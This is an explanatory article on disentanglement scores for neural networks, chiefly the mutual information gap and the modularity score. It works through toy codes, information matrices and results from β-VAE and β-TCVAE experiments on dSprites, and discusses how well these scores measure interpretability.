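# Modularity and mutual-information measures of disentanglement, and their limits as interpretability scores

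## Factors, codes and mutual information

Disentanglement scores measure how neatly the internal units of a neural network line up with the separate properties that vary in its data. Researchers developed most of them for models of images. Such a model may compress a picture of several thousand pixels into ten or so numbers, and the score measures how closely each number tracks a single property, such as the size of the object in the picture. Two of the best-known scores are the mutual information gap (MIG), introduced by Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, and the modularity score, introduced by Ridgeway and Mozer (2018) in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*, applied both ideas to networks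 that control robots and used the results to measure how interpretable those networks are.

### A dataset with known factors

The standard illustration is dSprites (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017), a dataset of 737,280 black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels. Each image contains one white square, ellipse or heart, at one of 6 scales, 40 rotations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. A property that varies across the data in this way is called a factor of variation, or factor. Every combination of values occurs exactly once (3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280), so the factors are statistically independent, and you can't infer a shape's position from its size. Matthey and colleagues describe the dataset as a "unit test". They generated each image from a list of factor values, so anyone can compare what a network has extracted with the true values. Chen and colleagues score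 their models on four of the factors (scale, rotation and the two positions) and treat shape as noise.

A network turns each of these pictures into a vector of numbers, called the picture's code. Each coordinate of the code is a unit. Chen and colleagues study variational autoencoders, which learn to compress a picture into a short code and rebuild the picture from it, without being given the factor values. The factors determine the picture, and the picture determines the code, up to any randomness in the network. A disentanglement score compares the factors with the code, without using the picture itself.

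### What counts as disentangled

Whether a pixel in a dSprites image is white or black depends on all the factors at once, including the shape's scale, rotation and position. A disentangled code is meant to undo this mixing. Ideally, one unit encodes scale, another encodes rotation, and each of the two position coordinates has its own unit.

Past that point, researchers disagree. Ridgeway and Mozer called the ideal code "somewhat up for debate", and six years later Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, still found no widely accepted definition and compared several. One common definition requires a change in one unit to correspond to a change in one factor, while another requires a change in one factor to change only one unit. A code with two units that both copy the scale meets the first definition but not the second.

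A deeper disagreement is over whether single units matter at all. In *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018) define disentanglement through transformations, such as moving an object or changing its colour. A code is disentangled if it splits into independent subspaces, each affected by only one kind of transformation. The axes within a subspace can point in any direction. The definition also rules out some lists of factors. For example, no code can give rotations of a solid object about the x, y and z axes a separate subspace each, because the result of turning an object about two axes depends on the order. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) also drops the requirement of one factor per neuron, on the grounds that a simple linear readout can isolate the factors as long as their directions are orthogonal.

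There is evidence that the choice of coordinates matters in practice. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) examined recurrent networks (networks with a memory that runs from one time step to the next) that had learned eleven cognitive tasks. They chose two tasks with no shared computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They then disabled parts of each network and computed an index of how selectively this damaged one task while sparing the other. In networks with one type of activation function, disabling chosen neurons separated the tasks clearly, with an index of 0.59. In networks with another type, tanh, the index for single neurons was 0.00, but it rose to 0.37 when they first rotated the coordinates and to 0.47 when they allowed a more general linear change. A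 network can therefore keep its computations separate even if a test on single neurons doesn't show it. MIG and the modularity score both evaluate units individually, so they give a low score to a code that separates the factors along directions that don't line up with the units. This is deliberate in MIG, which Chen and colleagues designed to detect whether factors line up with the axes.

The definitions also differ in how they treat factors that are correlated in the data. Almudévar and Ortega give the example of fruit. Yellow bananas are common and yellow strawberries are not, so a unit that encodes only shape will still carry information about colour. *Desiderata for Representation Learning* (2021) adopts a causal definition, under which two correlated features can count as disentangled if neither causes the other. The problem doesn't arise in dSprites because the dataset includes every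 combination of factors.

### Entropy and mutual information

Both scores need a number for how much a unit reveals about a factor. Information theory supplies one, and it starts from uncertainty. To learn of an event that had probability *p* is to gain log₂(1/*p*) bits, as Scarlett (2025), in *CS5275 Lecture 8*, sets out, so a rarer event brings more information. The entropy of a factor *F* is the average of this quantity over the factor's values:

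H(F) = Σ p(f) · log₂(1/p(f))

When a factor has *n* equally likely values, the sum reduces to log₂ *n*. In dSprites, each position factor therefore has an entropy of 5 bits, rotation has 5.32 bits, and scale has 2.58 bits.

Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that a second variable removes. For a unit *U* and a factor *F*,

I(U; F) = H(F) − H(F | U)

where H(F | U), the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about the factor that remains on average once one has seen the unit's value.

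In a toy version of dSprites with four equally likely pictures, a shape is either small (0) or large (1) and either on the left (0) or on the right (1). Size and side each have an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose a unit outputs the sum of the two numbers. An output of 0 occurs a quarter of the time and means the shape is small and on the left. An output of 2 also occurs a quarter of the time and means the shape is large and on the right. Both outputs determine the size. The output is 1 the other half of the time, when the shape is equally likely to be small and on the right or large and on the left, so size still has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy of size given the output is ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 bits, so the unit's mutual information with size is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bits. By symmetry, its mutual information with side is also 0.5 bits.

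Mutual information is never negative, and it equals zero exactly when the unit and the factor are independent. It cannot exceed the entropy of a discrete factor, because the conditional entropy in the formula cannot be negative. A unit reaches this maximum only if its value completely determines the factor's value. The maximum differs from factor to factor, which makes raw bits awkward to compare. In dSprites, 2.5 bits is nearly all the information about scale but only half the information about horizontal position. Chen and colleagues therefore divide mutual information by the factor's entropy.

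Real units usually have continuous outputs, so Ridgeway and Mozer sort them into 20 bins of equal width before computing mutual information. Mutual information does not depend on the order of a unit's values. Swapping the outputs 0 and 1 in the toy example would make the unit harder to read as a scale from "small and left" to "large and right", but its mutual information with either factor would stay at 0.5 bits.

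### The information matrix

The information matrix contains the mutual information between each unit and each factor, with one row per unit and one column per factor. Ridgeway and Mozer write the entry for unit *i* and factor *f* as m_if. For a code of ten units and the four dSprites factors, the matrix has forty entries.

In the toy world, a code whose first unit copies size and whose second copies side has this matrix, in bits:

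| | Size | Side |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the two units instead encode the sum and the difference of size and side, all four entries become 0.5. Both codes determine the picture completely, and only the matrix shows that the second spreads each factor over both units. The modularity score compares the largest entry in each unit's row with the others in that row. MIG takes the gap between the two largest entries in each factor's column.

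### Modularity, compactness and explicitness

Rows and columns correspond to different virtues in a code. Ridgeway and Mozer distinguish three properties:

- Modularity: each unit carries information about at most one factor.
- Compactness: each factor is carried by only one or a few units.
- Explicitness: a simple rule, for example a linear one, recovers the factor's value from the code.

Eastwood and Williams arrived at much the same list independently, under the names disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, and both vocabularies remain in use.

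The three properties can occur separately. Each of the last three codes below, all for the toy world of four pictures, has only one of them. With so few units, "one or a few" has to mean one.

| Code | Modular | Compact | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Copy*: one unit for size, one for side | yes | yes | yes |
| *Scatter*: two units for size and two for side; each is 0 when its factor is 0, and +1 or −1 at random when its factor is 1 | yes | no | no |
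| *Catalogue*: one unit numbers the pictures 0 to 3 in the order small-left, large-right, small-right, large-left; a second unit is always 0 | no | yes | no |
| *Slant*: one unit for the sum of size and side, one for the difference | no | no | yes |

In the scatter code, each unit carries one full bit of information about its own factor and none about the other, but a linear rule cannot separate the zeros from the plus and minus ones on either side. In the catalogue code, one unit encodes both factors. Along its scale, the size runs small, large, small, large and the side runs left, right, right, left, so no single threshold recovers either factor. The slant code is easy to decode, even though neither unit has a simple meaning by itself. Adding its two units gives twice the size, and subtracting them gives twice the side.

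Modularity alone is a weak requirement. Zhang and Sugiyama (2023) point out in *A Category-theoretical Meta-analysis of Definitions of Disentanglement* that a code which gives the same output for every picture is perfectly modular but useless. They conclude that modularity and explicitness together should define disentanglement, though by explicitness they mean only that some decoder, however complicated, can recover the factors.

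Ridgeway and Mozer had also left compactness out of the definition. They give the example of an angle. Encoded as a single number, it jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, although the two orientations are the same. Its sine and cosine change smoothly all the way round, so the pair is a better code even though it is less compact. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, repeat the argument and add that a facial expression, or the sounds in a stretch of speech, would hardly fit into one dimension. *Disentangled representations of microscopy images* (2025) uses MIG to measure compactness, so a model may score lower on MIG for a lack of compactness that Ridgeway and Mozer consider harmless.

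Modularity has another meaning in the study of graphs, where it measures how strongly a network divides into groups with dense connections inside each group and sparse connections between them. It depends only on the network's connections, so computing it requires no list of factors. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies the Louvain method, an algorithm for finding such groups, to networks that learned navigation tasks, and finds separate modules for horizontal and vertical movement. High graph modularity does not imply a high modularity score for disentanglement, or the reverse.

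### Why score a policy

A policy is a rule for acting that maps the perceived state of the environment to an action (Sutton and Barto, 2018, *Reinforcement Learning*). A neural policy is a network that computes this mapping, and its neurons are the units of interest. It might receive a car's camera images and return a steering angle. Wang and colleagues argue that people need to understand how such controllers reach their decisions because robots are often safety-critical.

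Disentanglement seems likely to help people understand a network because it would let them label each neuron. If a neuron tracks only a car's distance from the edge of the lane, an engineer can name it, monitor it, and perhaps predict what will happen when its value changes. This is harder with a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. *Bridging Compositional and Distributional Semantics* (Zhang, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) describes the same obstacle in language models. Chen and colleagues report a general belief that disentangled variables contain interpretable information. Experiments are still needed to test whether people understand a network better when its disentanglement score is higher.

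Unlike dSprites, a robot's experience isn't generated from a complete list of factors, so whoever scores a policy must first decide what the factors are. *GDLAM* (2026), which scores learned codes for robot actions, uses seven: six dimensions of movement at the end of the robot's arm, and the state of its gripper. Wang and colleagues instead derive their factors from decision trees, intended to capture a policy's skills and strategies.

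## The mutual information gap

The mutual information gap (MIG) came out of research on generative models, which learn to produce new data that resemble their training data. Researchers wanted these models to separate the factors in their codes without being trained on the factor values. They had several training methods that seemed to do this before they had a reliable way to compare the results.

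### InfoGAN and the β-VAE

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) builds on the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, turns random numbers into images and a second network is trained to distinguish these images from real ones. This training does not give any one of the random numbers a meaning. InfoGAN therefore divides the generator's input into noise *z* and a short code *c*, and adds a reward for images that reveal the code. The reward is the mutual information I(c; G(z, c)), where G(z, c) is the generated image. Its exact value depends on the probability of each code given an image, which is hard to compute, so another network estimates that probability. The estimate gives a lower bound on the mutual information, and training raises this bound.

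The experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, began with a code of ten equally likely values. The bound soon reached the code's full entropy of 3.32 bits, while an ordinary GAN made little use of the same code. The next experiment added two continuous codes. Changing the ten-valued code usually changed the digit, and pairing each of its values with a digit gave a classifier with a 5% error rate. One continuous code controlled the slant of the digits and the other their width, judging by how the images looked when one code was varied at a time.

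Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, worked with the variational autoencoder (VAE) instead. Its encoder doesn't assign a picture *x* one fixed code. For each unit it produces a bell curve, whose mean and width depend on the picture, and it draws the unit's value from that curve. A decoder then rebuilds the picture from the code *z*. If q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution and p(x|z) the decoder's, training maximises the average over all pictures of

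E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second is a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(q/p) over values drawn from *q*. It measures how far *q* is from *p* and equals zero only when the two are the same. Here, under the reference distribution p(z), each unit independently follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An ordinary VAE has β = 1. Higgins and colleagues raised β above 1, expecting the heavier penalty to push the network towards an efficient code with a separate unit for each independent factor.

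In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018) explain the effect by treating each unit as a noisy channel. A unit that has the standard bell curve for every picture adds no penalty and carries no information. It can carry information only if its curves move apart or become narrower, and either change raises the penalty. Under a heavy penalty, the network therefore encodes only what improves the reconstruction most. Burgess and colleagues demonstrated this with a simplified model of dSprites, raising the permitted penalty step by step. Below about 7 bits, the model encoded only position. Its images also had the right scale at 10.5 bits, the right shape at 22 bits and the right rotation at 34 bits.

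This ordering may also explain why units line up with factors. Each factor needs its own level of precision, and the encoder can set precision only unit by unit, so giving each factor a separate unit works best. In another test, the only factors were the horizontal and vertical position of a blurred spot. An ordinary VAE spread these two factors over four units, while a β-VAE with β = 150 used two units.

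### Three parts of the penalty

It takes only 19.5 bits to single out one of the 737,280 dSprites images. In the experiment with the rising penalty, then, almost 15 of the final 34 bits must have paid for something other than information about the picture. Chen and colleagues, in the 2018 paper that introduced MIG, showed exactly what the penalty contains. They numbered the pictures, wrote *n* for a picture's number and q(z) for the distribution of codes over the whole dataset, and split the average penalty into three terms:

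average KL(q(z|n) ‖ p(z)) = I(z; n) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(z_j)) + Σ KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j))

- Index-code mutual information, I(z; n), is the amount a code reveals about which picture it came from.
- Total correlation, KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ q(z_j)), measures how far the units are from being statistically independent of one another. For two units, it equals the mutual information between them.
- Dimension-wise divergence, Σ KL(q(z_j) ‖ p(z_j)), measures how far each unit's overall distribution lies from the standard bell curve.

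The penalty averages the logarithm of q(z|n)/p(z), and this ratio is the product of q(z|n)/q(z), q(z)/∏ q(z_j), and ∏ q(z_j)/p(z). The logarithm turns the product into a sum of three parts, whose averages are the three terms. The last part splits into one piece per unit because the units are independent under the reference distribution p(z).

In the toy world of four pictures, if one unit copies size and another copies side, the units are independent and their total correlation is 0. If the units instead encode the sum and the difference of size and side, each has an entropy of 1.5 bits and their joint entropy is 2 bits, so the total correlation is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit.

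A β-VAE multiplies all three terms by β. It therefore penalizes the information that codes carry about pictures, although InfoGAN had obtained good results by increasing a similar quantity. Chen and colleagues argued that the β-VAE succeeds only because of the total correlation term. To test this, they built the β-TCVAE, which applies β only to total correlation and leaves the other two terms at their ordinary weight. Kim and Mnih (2018), in *Disentangling by Factorising*, independently proposed an equivalent objective called FactorVAE.

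The two methods differ in how they estimate total correlation, which is hard to compute because q(z) depends on every picture in the dataset. Kim and Mnih train an extra network to tell real codes from codes made by shuffling each unit's values between pictures. Chen and colleagues use a weighted average over each small batch of training pictures. This estimate is biased but needs no extra network or settings.

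Low total correlation isn't enough to show disentanglement. Kim and Mnih point out that a code of pure noise has a total correlation of zero and contains no information about the data. Informative codes can fail too. In the "catalogue" code for the toy world, one unit gives each of the four pictures its own number and the other is always 0. The total correlation is zero because a constant is independent of everything, yet the first unit mixes size and side. To find out whether reducing total correlation separates the factors, researchers need a score that compares units with factors directly.

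### How MIG is calculated

The calculation starts with the information matrix, which Chen and colleagues estimate from the encoder's bell curves. To find what a unit reveals about scale in dSprites, for example, they take the 122,880 images at one scale and average the unit's curves over them. This gives the distribution of the unit's values at that scale. If the distributions for all six scales coincide, the unit reveals nothing about scale, and if they don't overlap at all, its value determines the scale. In symbols,

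I(U; F) = H(U) − H(U | F)

This is the earlier formula with unit and factor exchanged, and it gives the same result because mutual information is symmetric. Chen and colleagues draw 10,000 samples for each value of a factor, and the whole calculation takes a few minutes. Later implementations often sort each unit's mean value into bins instead, as in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020).

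The next step is to find the two largest entries in each factor's column, which belong to the most informative unit and the runner-up. The gap between them, divided by the factor's entropy, is the factor's own score. MIG is the average of these scores over all *K* factors:

MIG = (1/K) Σ_f [m_(1)f − m_(2)f] / H(f)

Here m_(1)f and m_(2)f are the largest and second-largest entries in the column of factor *f*. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 only if, for every factor, one unit determines the factor completely and no other unit carries information about it.

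Suppose that a code has four units and that the data have three factors, A, B and C, each with an entropy of 2 bits. The information matrix, in bits, is:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Gap | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Gap divided by entropy | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

MIG is (0 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.40.

Factor A contributes nothing to the MIG because two units each carry 90% of the information about it, which leaves no gap between them. Factors B and C contribute equally. Unit 3 carries 1.5 bits about B, but unit 4 carries 0.3 bits, which reduces the gap to 1.2 bits. No second unit carries information about C, but the best unit has only 1.2 of the 2 bits. A low MIG can therefore mean either that several units share a factor or that no unit carries much information about it.

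### Why a gap

A simpler score would divide the largest entry in each column by the factor's entropy and average the results, ignoring the second-largest entry. The four-unit code would then score (0.9 + 0.75 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.75. Chen and colleagues give two reasons for subtracting the second-largest entry.

Rotation is one cause of a low MIG. If a code's axes don't line up with the factors, each unit may carry a fair amount of information about several factors. In the sum-and-difference code, for example, every entry in the mutual-information matrix is 0.5 bits, so the simpler score would be 0.5, but each gap is zero and so is MIG.

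MIG also penalizes duplication. Chen and colleagues consider it unnecessary for a second unit to carry information about a factor that one unit already encodes reliably. Factor A scores zero in the example because unit 2 repeats unit 1. If unit 2 carried no information instead, A would score 0.9 and MIG would rise from 0.40 to 0.70.

The argument about duplication doesn't hold for every factor, as Ridgeway and Mozer's example of the angle shows. When Carbonneau and colleagues encoded each of four angles by its sine and cosine, MIG was 0.0. They also compared codes that repeat each factor in two units with codes that repeat it in four. MIG was 0.0 for both, because it compares only the two units most informative about each factor. Eastwood and Williams's completeness score, which takes all the units into account, fell from 0.7 with two copies to 0.4 with four.

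### Compact codes and pure units

MIG looks down the columns of the information matrix, so it tests compactness. It doesn't directly test modularity, that is, whether each unit is pure. The four toy codes of the previous section make the difference plain:

| Code | Modular | Compact | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Copy*: one unit per factor | yes | yes | 1 |
| *Scatter*: two units per factor | yes | no | 0 |
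| *Catalogue*: one unit for both factors, one constant unit | no | yes | 1 |
| *Slant*: sum and difference | no | no | 0 |

The catalogue code gets a perfect score. Its first unit determines both size and side, and its second carries no information about either, so the gap for each factor is one bit.

The same thing can happen in the four-unit example. Suppose the 1.2 bits about C move from unit 4 to unit 3. Unit 3's row becomes (0, 1.5, 1.2), and unit 4 keeps only its 0.3 bits about B. Unit 3 was pure and now mixes two factors heavily, but MIG is still 0.40 because each column contains the same numbers in a different order. Reordering the entries within a column never changes the score.

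An impure unit does lower MIG when it has the second-highest mutual information with some factor. In the original matrix, unit 4 carries 0.3 bits about B. Without those 0.3 bits, B would score 0.75 instead of 0.6, and MIG would be 0.45. The reduction does not depend on the unit's impurity, though, because a separate unit carrying only the same 0.3 bits about B would lower MIG just as much.

Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019), in *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, examined five scores and argued that only MIG reliably reflects its intended property, that a change in one factor changes only one unit. They also observed that any code with a single unit has this property, even though that unit could mix, for example, the length and width of rectangles. Li, Murkute and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations*, noticed the same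 limitation and proposed a companion score computed along the rows of the mutual-information matrix.

Chen and colleagues' own models contain units of this sort. They trained a β-TCVAE on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and found 15 recognisable attributes by varying one unit at a time. According to their labels, moustaches and glasses shared a unit. An explanation of that unit would have to include both, and a high MIG wouldn't have ruled out such sharing.

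### The case against classifier scores

When Chen and colleagues proposed MIG, the usual alternative was the score Higgins and colleagues had introduced with the β-VAE. To compute it, one picks a factor, such as scale, and generates pairs of images that share a scale but vary at random in everything else. The encoder turns each image into a code. Units that encode scale should differ little within a pair, so the absolute differences between the two codes, averaged over a batch of *L* pairs, should indicate which factor was fixed. A linear classifier predicts the fixed factor from these averages, and its accuracy is the score. On dSprites, a β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.23%, InfoGAN 73.5% and an ordinary VAE 61.58%.

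Chen and colleagues had two main objections. The first was that the score doesn't detect whether each factor lines up with a single unit, since a linear classifier can combine several units to identify a factor. For instance, the β = 4 model that Higgins and colleagues display uses two units for rotation, apparently its sine and cosine.

The second problem was that the classifier-based score depends on arbitrary settings. Chen and colleagues computed it for 20 trained VAEs with different batch sizes. Larger batches raised the scores, shrank the differences between models and changed how the models ranked. Mutual information is a property of the unit and the factor, so it needs no classifier to tune, although it still has to be estimated.

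Kim and Mnih found a more basic flaw, which is that the classifier can reach 100% accuracy when the code separates all the factors except one. It can identify the missing factor by elimination when none of the others has stayed fixed. They trained a β-VAE that encoded horizontal position, vertical position and scale but not rotation, and it still got a perfect score. Their replacement metric finds the unit that varies least while a factor is fixed, then uses a majority vote to predict the factor from that unit. This detects alignment with single units and avoids having to choose classifier settings, but Chen and colleagues note that it still depends on the batch size.

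Chen and colleagues trained 200 β-VAEs with different values of β and random starting points to see how much the choice of score matters. MIG and the Higgins score mostly agreed on the best models. The largest disagreement was over a model that ranked above 75% of the others on the Higgins score but above only 26% on MIG. Plots of its units against the factors showed that only scale was cleanly separated. The position units were not aligned with the axes, and two units encoded rotation in opposite directions.

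The misaligned position units support Chen and colleagues' case if the aim is to label units one at a time. The mirrored rotation units are weaker evidence, since each could encode only rotation. The mutual information gap gives them a lower score because it rewards compact codes, which the Higgins score was not designed to do.

### The 2018 experiments

Chen and colleagues compared training methods on dSprites and 3D Faces, two datasets with known, independent factors. The factors in 3D Faces, a set of synthetic heads, are azimuth (the direction the head faces, 21 values), elevation (11 values) and lighting (11 values). They treated the 50 identities in 3D Faces as noise, as they did the shapes in dSprites.

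As β rose, the β-TCVAE reached higher MIG scores than the β-VAE and remained a better statistical model of the data. At high values, the β-VAE's penalty on index-code mutual information left its latent units with too little information about the data. However, removing that penalty from the β-TCVAE made no significant difference. Chen et al. concluded that only the weight on total correlation was worth tuning.

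They then fixed β at 4 for the β-VAE and 6 for the β-TCVAE, trained each method from many random starting points, and compared the spread of scores. The β-TCVAE generally had the highest median MIG, but its results were uneven. About half the runs scored relatively well, and the rest could still do poorly. On 3D Faces, even its low outliers beat the median scores of the ordinary VAE and InfoGAN.

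The comparison with FactorVAE is less informative. Chen and colleagues trained it on dSprites with fully connected layers, and they found that it performed badly with this design. They also chose the values of β for their own method and the β-VAE from the earlier results, measured with MIG.

Between the best individual models the difference was small. On dSprites, the best β-TCVAE scored 0.53 and the best β-VAE 0.50. These figures look low on a scale that ends at 1, so the authors plotted units against factors for models with a range of scores:

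| MIG | Appearance of the code on dSprites |
|---|---|
| about 0 | extremely entangled |
| about 0.2 | still entangled, with some structure |
| about 0.3 | much more disentangled, with some mixing left |
| about 0.4 | units aligned with factors, but rotation still entangled |
| about 0.5 | aligned and disentangled |

Good models score well below 1 for two reasons. A square or an ellipse looks the same after half a turn, so no unit can recover the full 5.32 bits of rotation. A unit that determined its factor exactly would also need extremely narrow bell curves, which would produce a spiky distribution and a large dimension-wise penalty. A MIG of 0.5 on dSprites therefore doesn't mean that the code is half disentangled, and it may be close to the best this kind of model can achieve.

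A smaller experiment on 3D Faces varied only the head's pose and made some poses up to four times as likely as others. Disentangled models became rarer, but the β-TCVAE still outperformed the β-VAE and InfoGAN.

### Total correlation and MIG

The 2018 paper's central claim was that reducing total correlation produces disentangled codes. To test it, Chen and colleagues averaged total correlation and MIG over 40 random starting points for each value of β and plotted one against the other. For the β-TCVAE, lower total correlation was strongly associated with higher MIG on both datasets. The association was weaker for the β-VAE. At the same total correlation, the β-TCVAE generally had the higher MIG, which suggests that independence helps most when the code remains informative.

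These averages show what generally happens when β changes. They don't show that a low total correlation identifies a good model among runs with the same β, and β-TCVAE runs varied widely.

Locatello and colleagues later tested the idea on a much larger scale, training more than 14,000 models. They used six methods, including the β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on eight datasets, with 50 random starting points for each setting. The starting point and the strength of the penalty seemed to matter more than the choice of method. The researchers also found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without the factor values. MIG can't be used for this because computing it requires those values.

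They also proved that independence alone can't identify the factors. For any code with independent units, there are infinitely many ways to mix all the units into a new code with exactly the same distribution. A method trained only on the pictures cannot distinguish the two codes. If it finds the right factors, this must be partly because its built-in assumptions happen to suit the data.

What counts as the code is a further complication. Chen and colleagues measured both total correlation and MIG on values sampled from the encoder's bell curves, but people who use a trained model usually take the mean of each curve. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) reported that, on a coloured version of dSprites, a heavier penalty lowered the total correlation of the sampled values and raised that of the means for nearly every method. Locatello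 and colleagues found that the means' total correlation rose substantially for both the β-VAE and the β-TCVAE.

Noise can produce this result. Suppose two units always have the same mean, this mean has a variance of 0.1 across pictures, and each unit adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9. The drawn values then have a correlation of 0.1 and, if everything is normally distributed, a total correlation of about 0.007 bits, even though the means are identical. *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) generalizes the argument with a limit on the drawn values' total correlation that holds for any distribution of the means. A training method can therefore meet its target for total correlation while the means, which people actually use as the code, remain entangled.

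## The modularity score

The modularity score compares the entries within each row of the information matrix to test whether units each track only one factor. A high MIG doesn't guarantee that they do. Ridgeway and Mozer developed the score to evaluate a new training method.

### Deep embeddings and the F-statistic loss

A deep embedding is a code in which inputs of the same class lie close together and inputs of different classes lie far apart. For instance, a network may turn photographs of pedestrians into vectors that are similar when the photographs show the same person. Embeddings are useful for few-shot learning, which means learning a new class from a handful of examples. Given a few photographs of a new person, one can recognise that person in later photographs by finding the nearest vector, without retraining the network.

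An embedding makes one property of the input explicit, namely its class, while a disentangled code should make several properties explicit. Ridgeway and Mozer proposed a single loss (the quantity that training minimises) for both purposes. It uses the F statistic, a standard tool for testing whether groups have different means. For one unit and two classes with n₁ and n₂ examples,

s = (n₁ + n₂ − 2) · Σ nᵢ(z̄ᵢ − z̄)² / Σ (zᵢⱼ − z̄ᵢ)²

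Here zᵢⱼ is the unit's value for example *j* of class *i*, z̄ᵢ is the mean of class *i*, and z̄ is the average of the two class means. The statistic *s* is large when the class means are far apart compared with the spread inside each class. The loss converts it into Φ, the probability of getting a smaller *s* if the two classes had the same mean.

Suppose a unit outputs 1, 2, 2 and 3 for four photographs of one person and 2, 3, 3 and 4 for four photographs of another. Then *s* is 3 and Φ is 0.87. If the second person's values are 5, 6, 6 and 7 instead, *s* is 48 and Φ is 0.9995, so further training would hardly change this unit.

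For each pair of classes, the method selects the *d* units that already separate them best and raises Φ on those units alone by minimising the sum of −ln Φ. The other units can have the same values for both classes. Two cartoon characters who differ only in their hair can therefore differ on a unit for hair and match on the others. The loss depends on the choice of axes, unlike losses based on distances between whole vectors, which don't change when the code is rotated.

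As an embedding method, the method was about as accurate as its best competitors. In one test of recognising pedestrians, it identified 90.2% correctly, against 86.1% for the runner-up. It scored 84.2% in a second test, against 84.5% for the best method, and 55.2% in a test on birds, against 59.1%. Ridgeway and Mozer's main argument for the method was that it produced better disentangled codes, so they needed a way to measure disentanglement.

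### Calculating the modularity score

The calculation treats each unit separately. Take the unit's row of the information matrix, with one entry m_if for each of the *N* factors, and call the largest entry θ_i. Next, write down a "template", a row with θ_i in the same position and zeros everywhere else. This is what the row would look like if the unit carried the same information about its main factor and none about the others. The unit's deviation from the template is

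δ_i = Σ_f (m_if − t_if)² / (θ_i² (N − 1))

where t_if is the template's entry for factor *f*. The largest entry matches the template exactly, so only the other N − 1 entries contribute to the sum. None of them can exceed θ_i, so the deviation lies between 0, for a perfectly modular unit, and 1, for a unit that is equally informative about every factor. The unit's score is 1 − δ_i, and the modularity score of the code is the average over its units.

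The four-unit code from the previous section has three factors, so N − 1 is 2. Its scores are:

| | A | B | C | Deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 2 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Unit 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.3² / (1.2² × 2) = 0.03 | 0.97 |

The average is 0.99, although the same code has a MIG of only 0.40.

Unit 4 loses very little, even though a fifth of the information in its row concerns the wrong factor, because squaring shrinks small entries and dividing by N − 1 then halves the result. However, the sum includes every factor, while MIG uses only the top two units for each factor. *Towards an Improved Metric for Evaluating Disentangled Representations* (2024) counts the inclusion of every factor as a strength, because the score then reflects how far a unit departs from modularity.

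### Explicitness

The companion score, explicitness, uses the whole code at once. For each value of each factor, such as green hair, Ridgeway and Mozer train a logistic regression to distinguish inputs with that value from all others. This classifier computes a weighted sum of the units and converts it into a probability. They measure the area under its ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a random input with green hair gets a higher probability than a random input without it, with ties counting as half. Explicitness is the average AUC over all values of all factors.

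Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the useful part of the scale runs from 0.5 to 1. Carbonneau and colleagues point out that the explicitness score needs rescaling before it can be compared with scores that start at 0. An explicitness of 0.9, for example, becomes 0.8.

In *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, Do and Tran (2019) dismiss explicitness as a way to avoid computing the mutual information between a factor and the whole code. But the two quantities can differ widely. In the "scatter" code for the toy world, each size unit alone determines size completely. However, because these units take a random sign for large shapes, any weighted sum puts large shapes above small ones exactly as often as below, so the AUC is 0.5. Ridgeway and Mozer chose a linear classifier because later layers of a network usually start by taking weighted sums of their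 inputs, so information that a weighted sum can't extract is harder to use.

All four toy codes can now have three scores:

| Code | Modularity score | Explicitness | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Copy*: one unit per factor | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *Scatter*: two units per factor, with random signs | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| *Catalogue*: one unit for both factors, one constant unit | 0 | 0.625 | 1 |
| *Slant*: sum and difference | 0 | 1 | 0 |

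For the catalogue code, the modularity score of 0 comes from the first unit. The constant unit has no defined score.

### Why the modularity score and MIG disagree

Duplication accounts for much of the difference between 0.99 and 0.40 in the four-unit example. Units 1 and 2 both encode only factor A, so each has a perfect modularity score, but the gap for A is zero. Sepliarskaia and colleagues give a similar example with a dataset of rectangles, where one code consists of length, length squared, width and width cubed. Every unit depends on a single factor, so the modularity score is 1, but MIG is 0 because each factor has two equally informative units.

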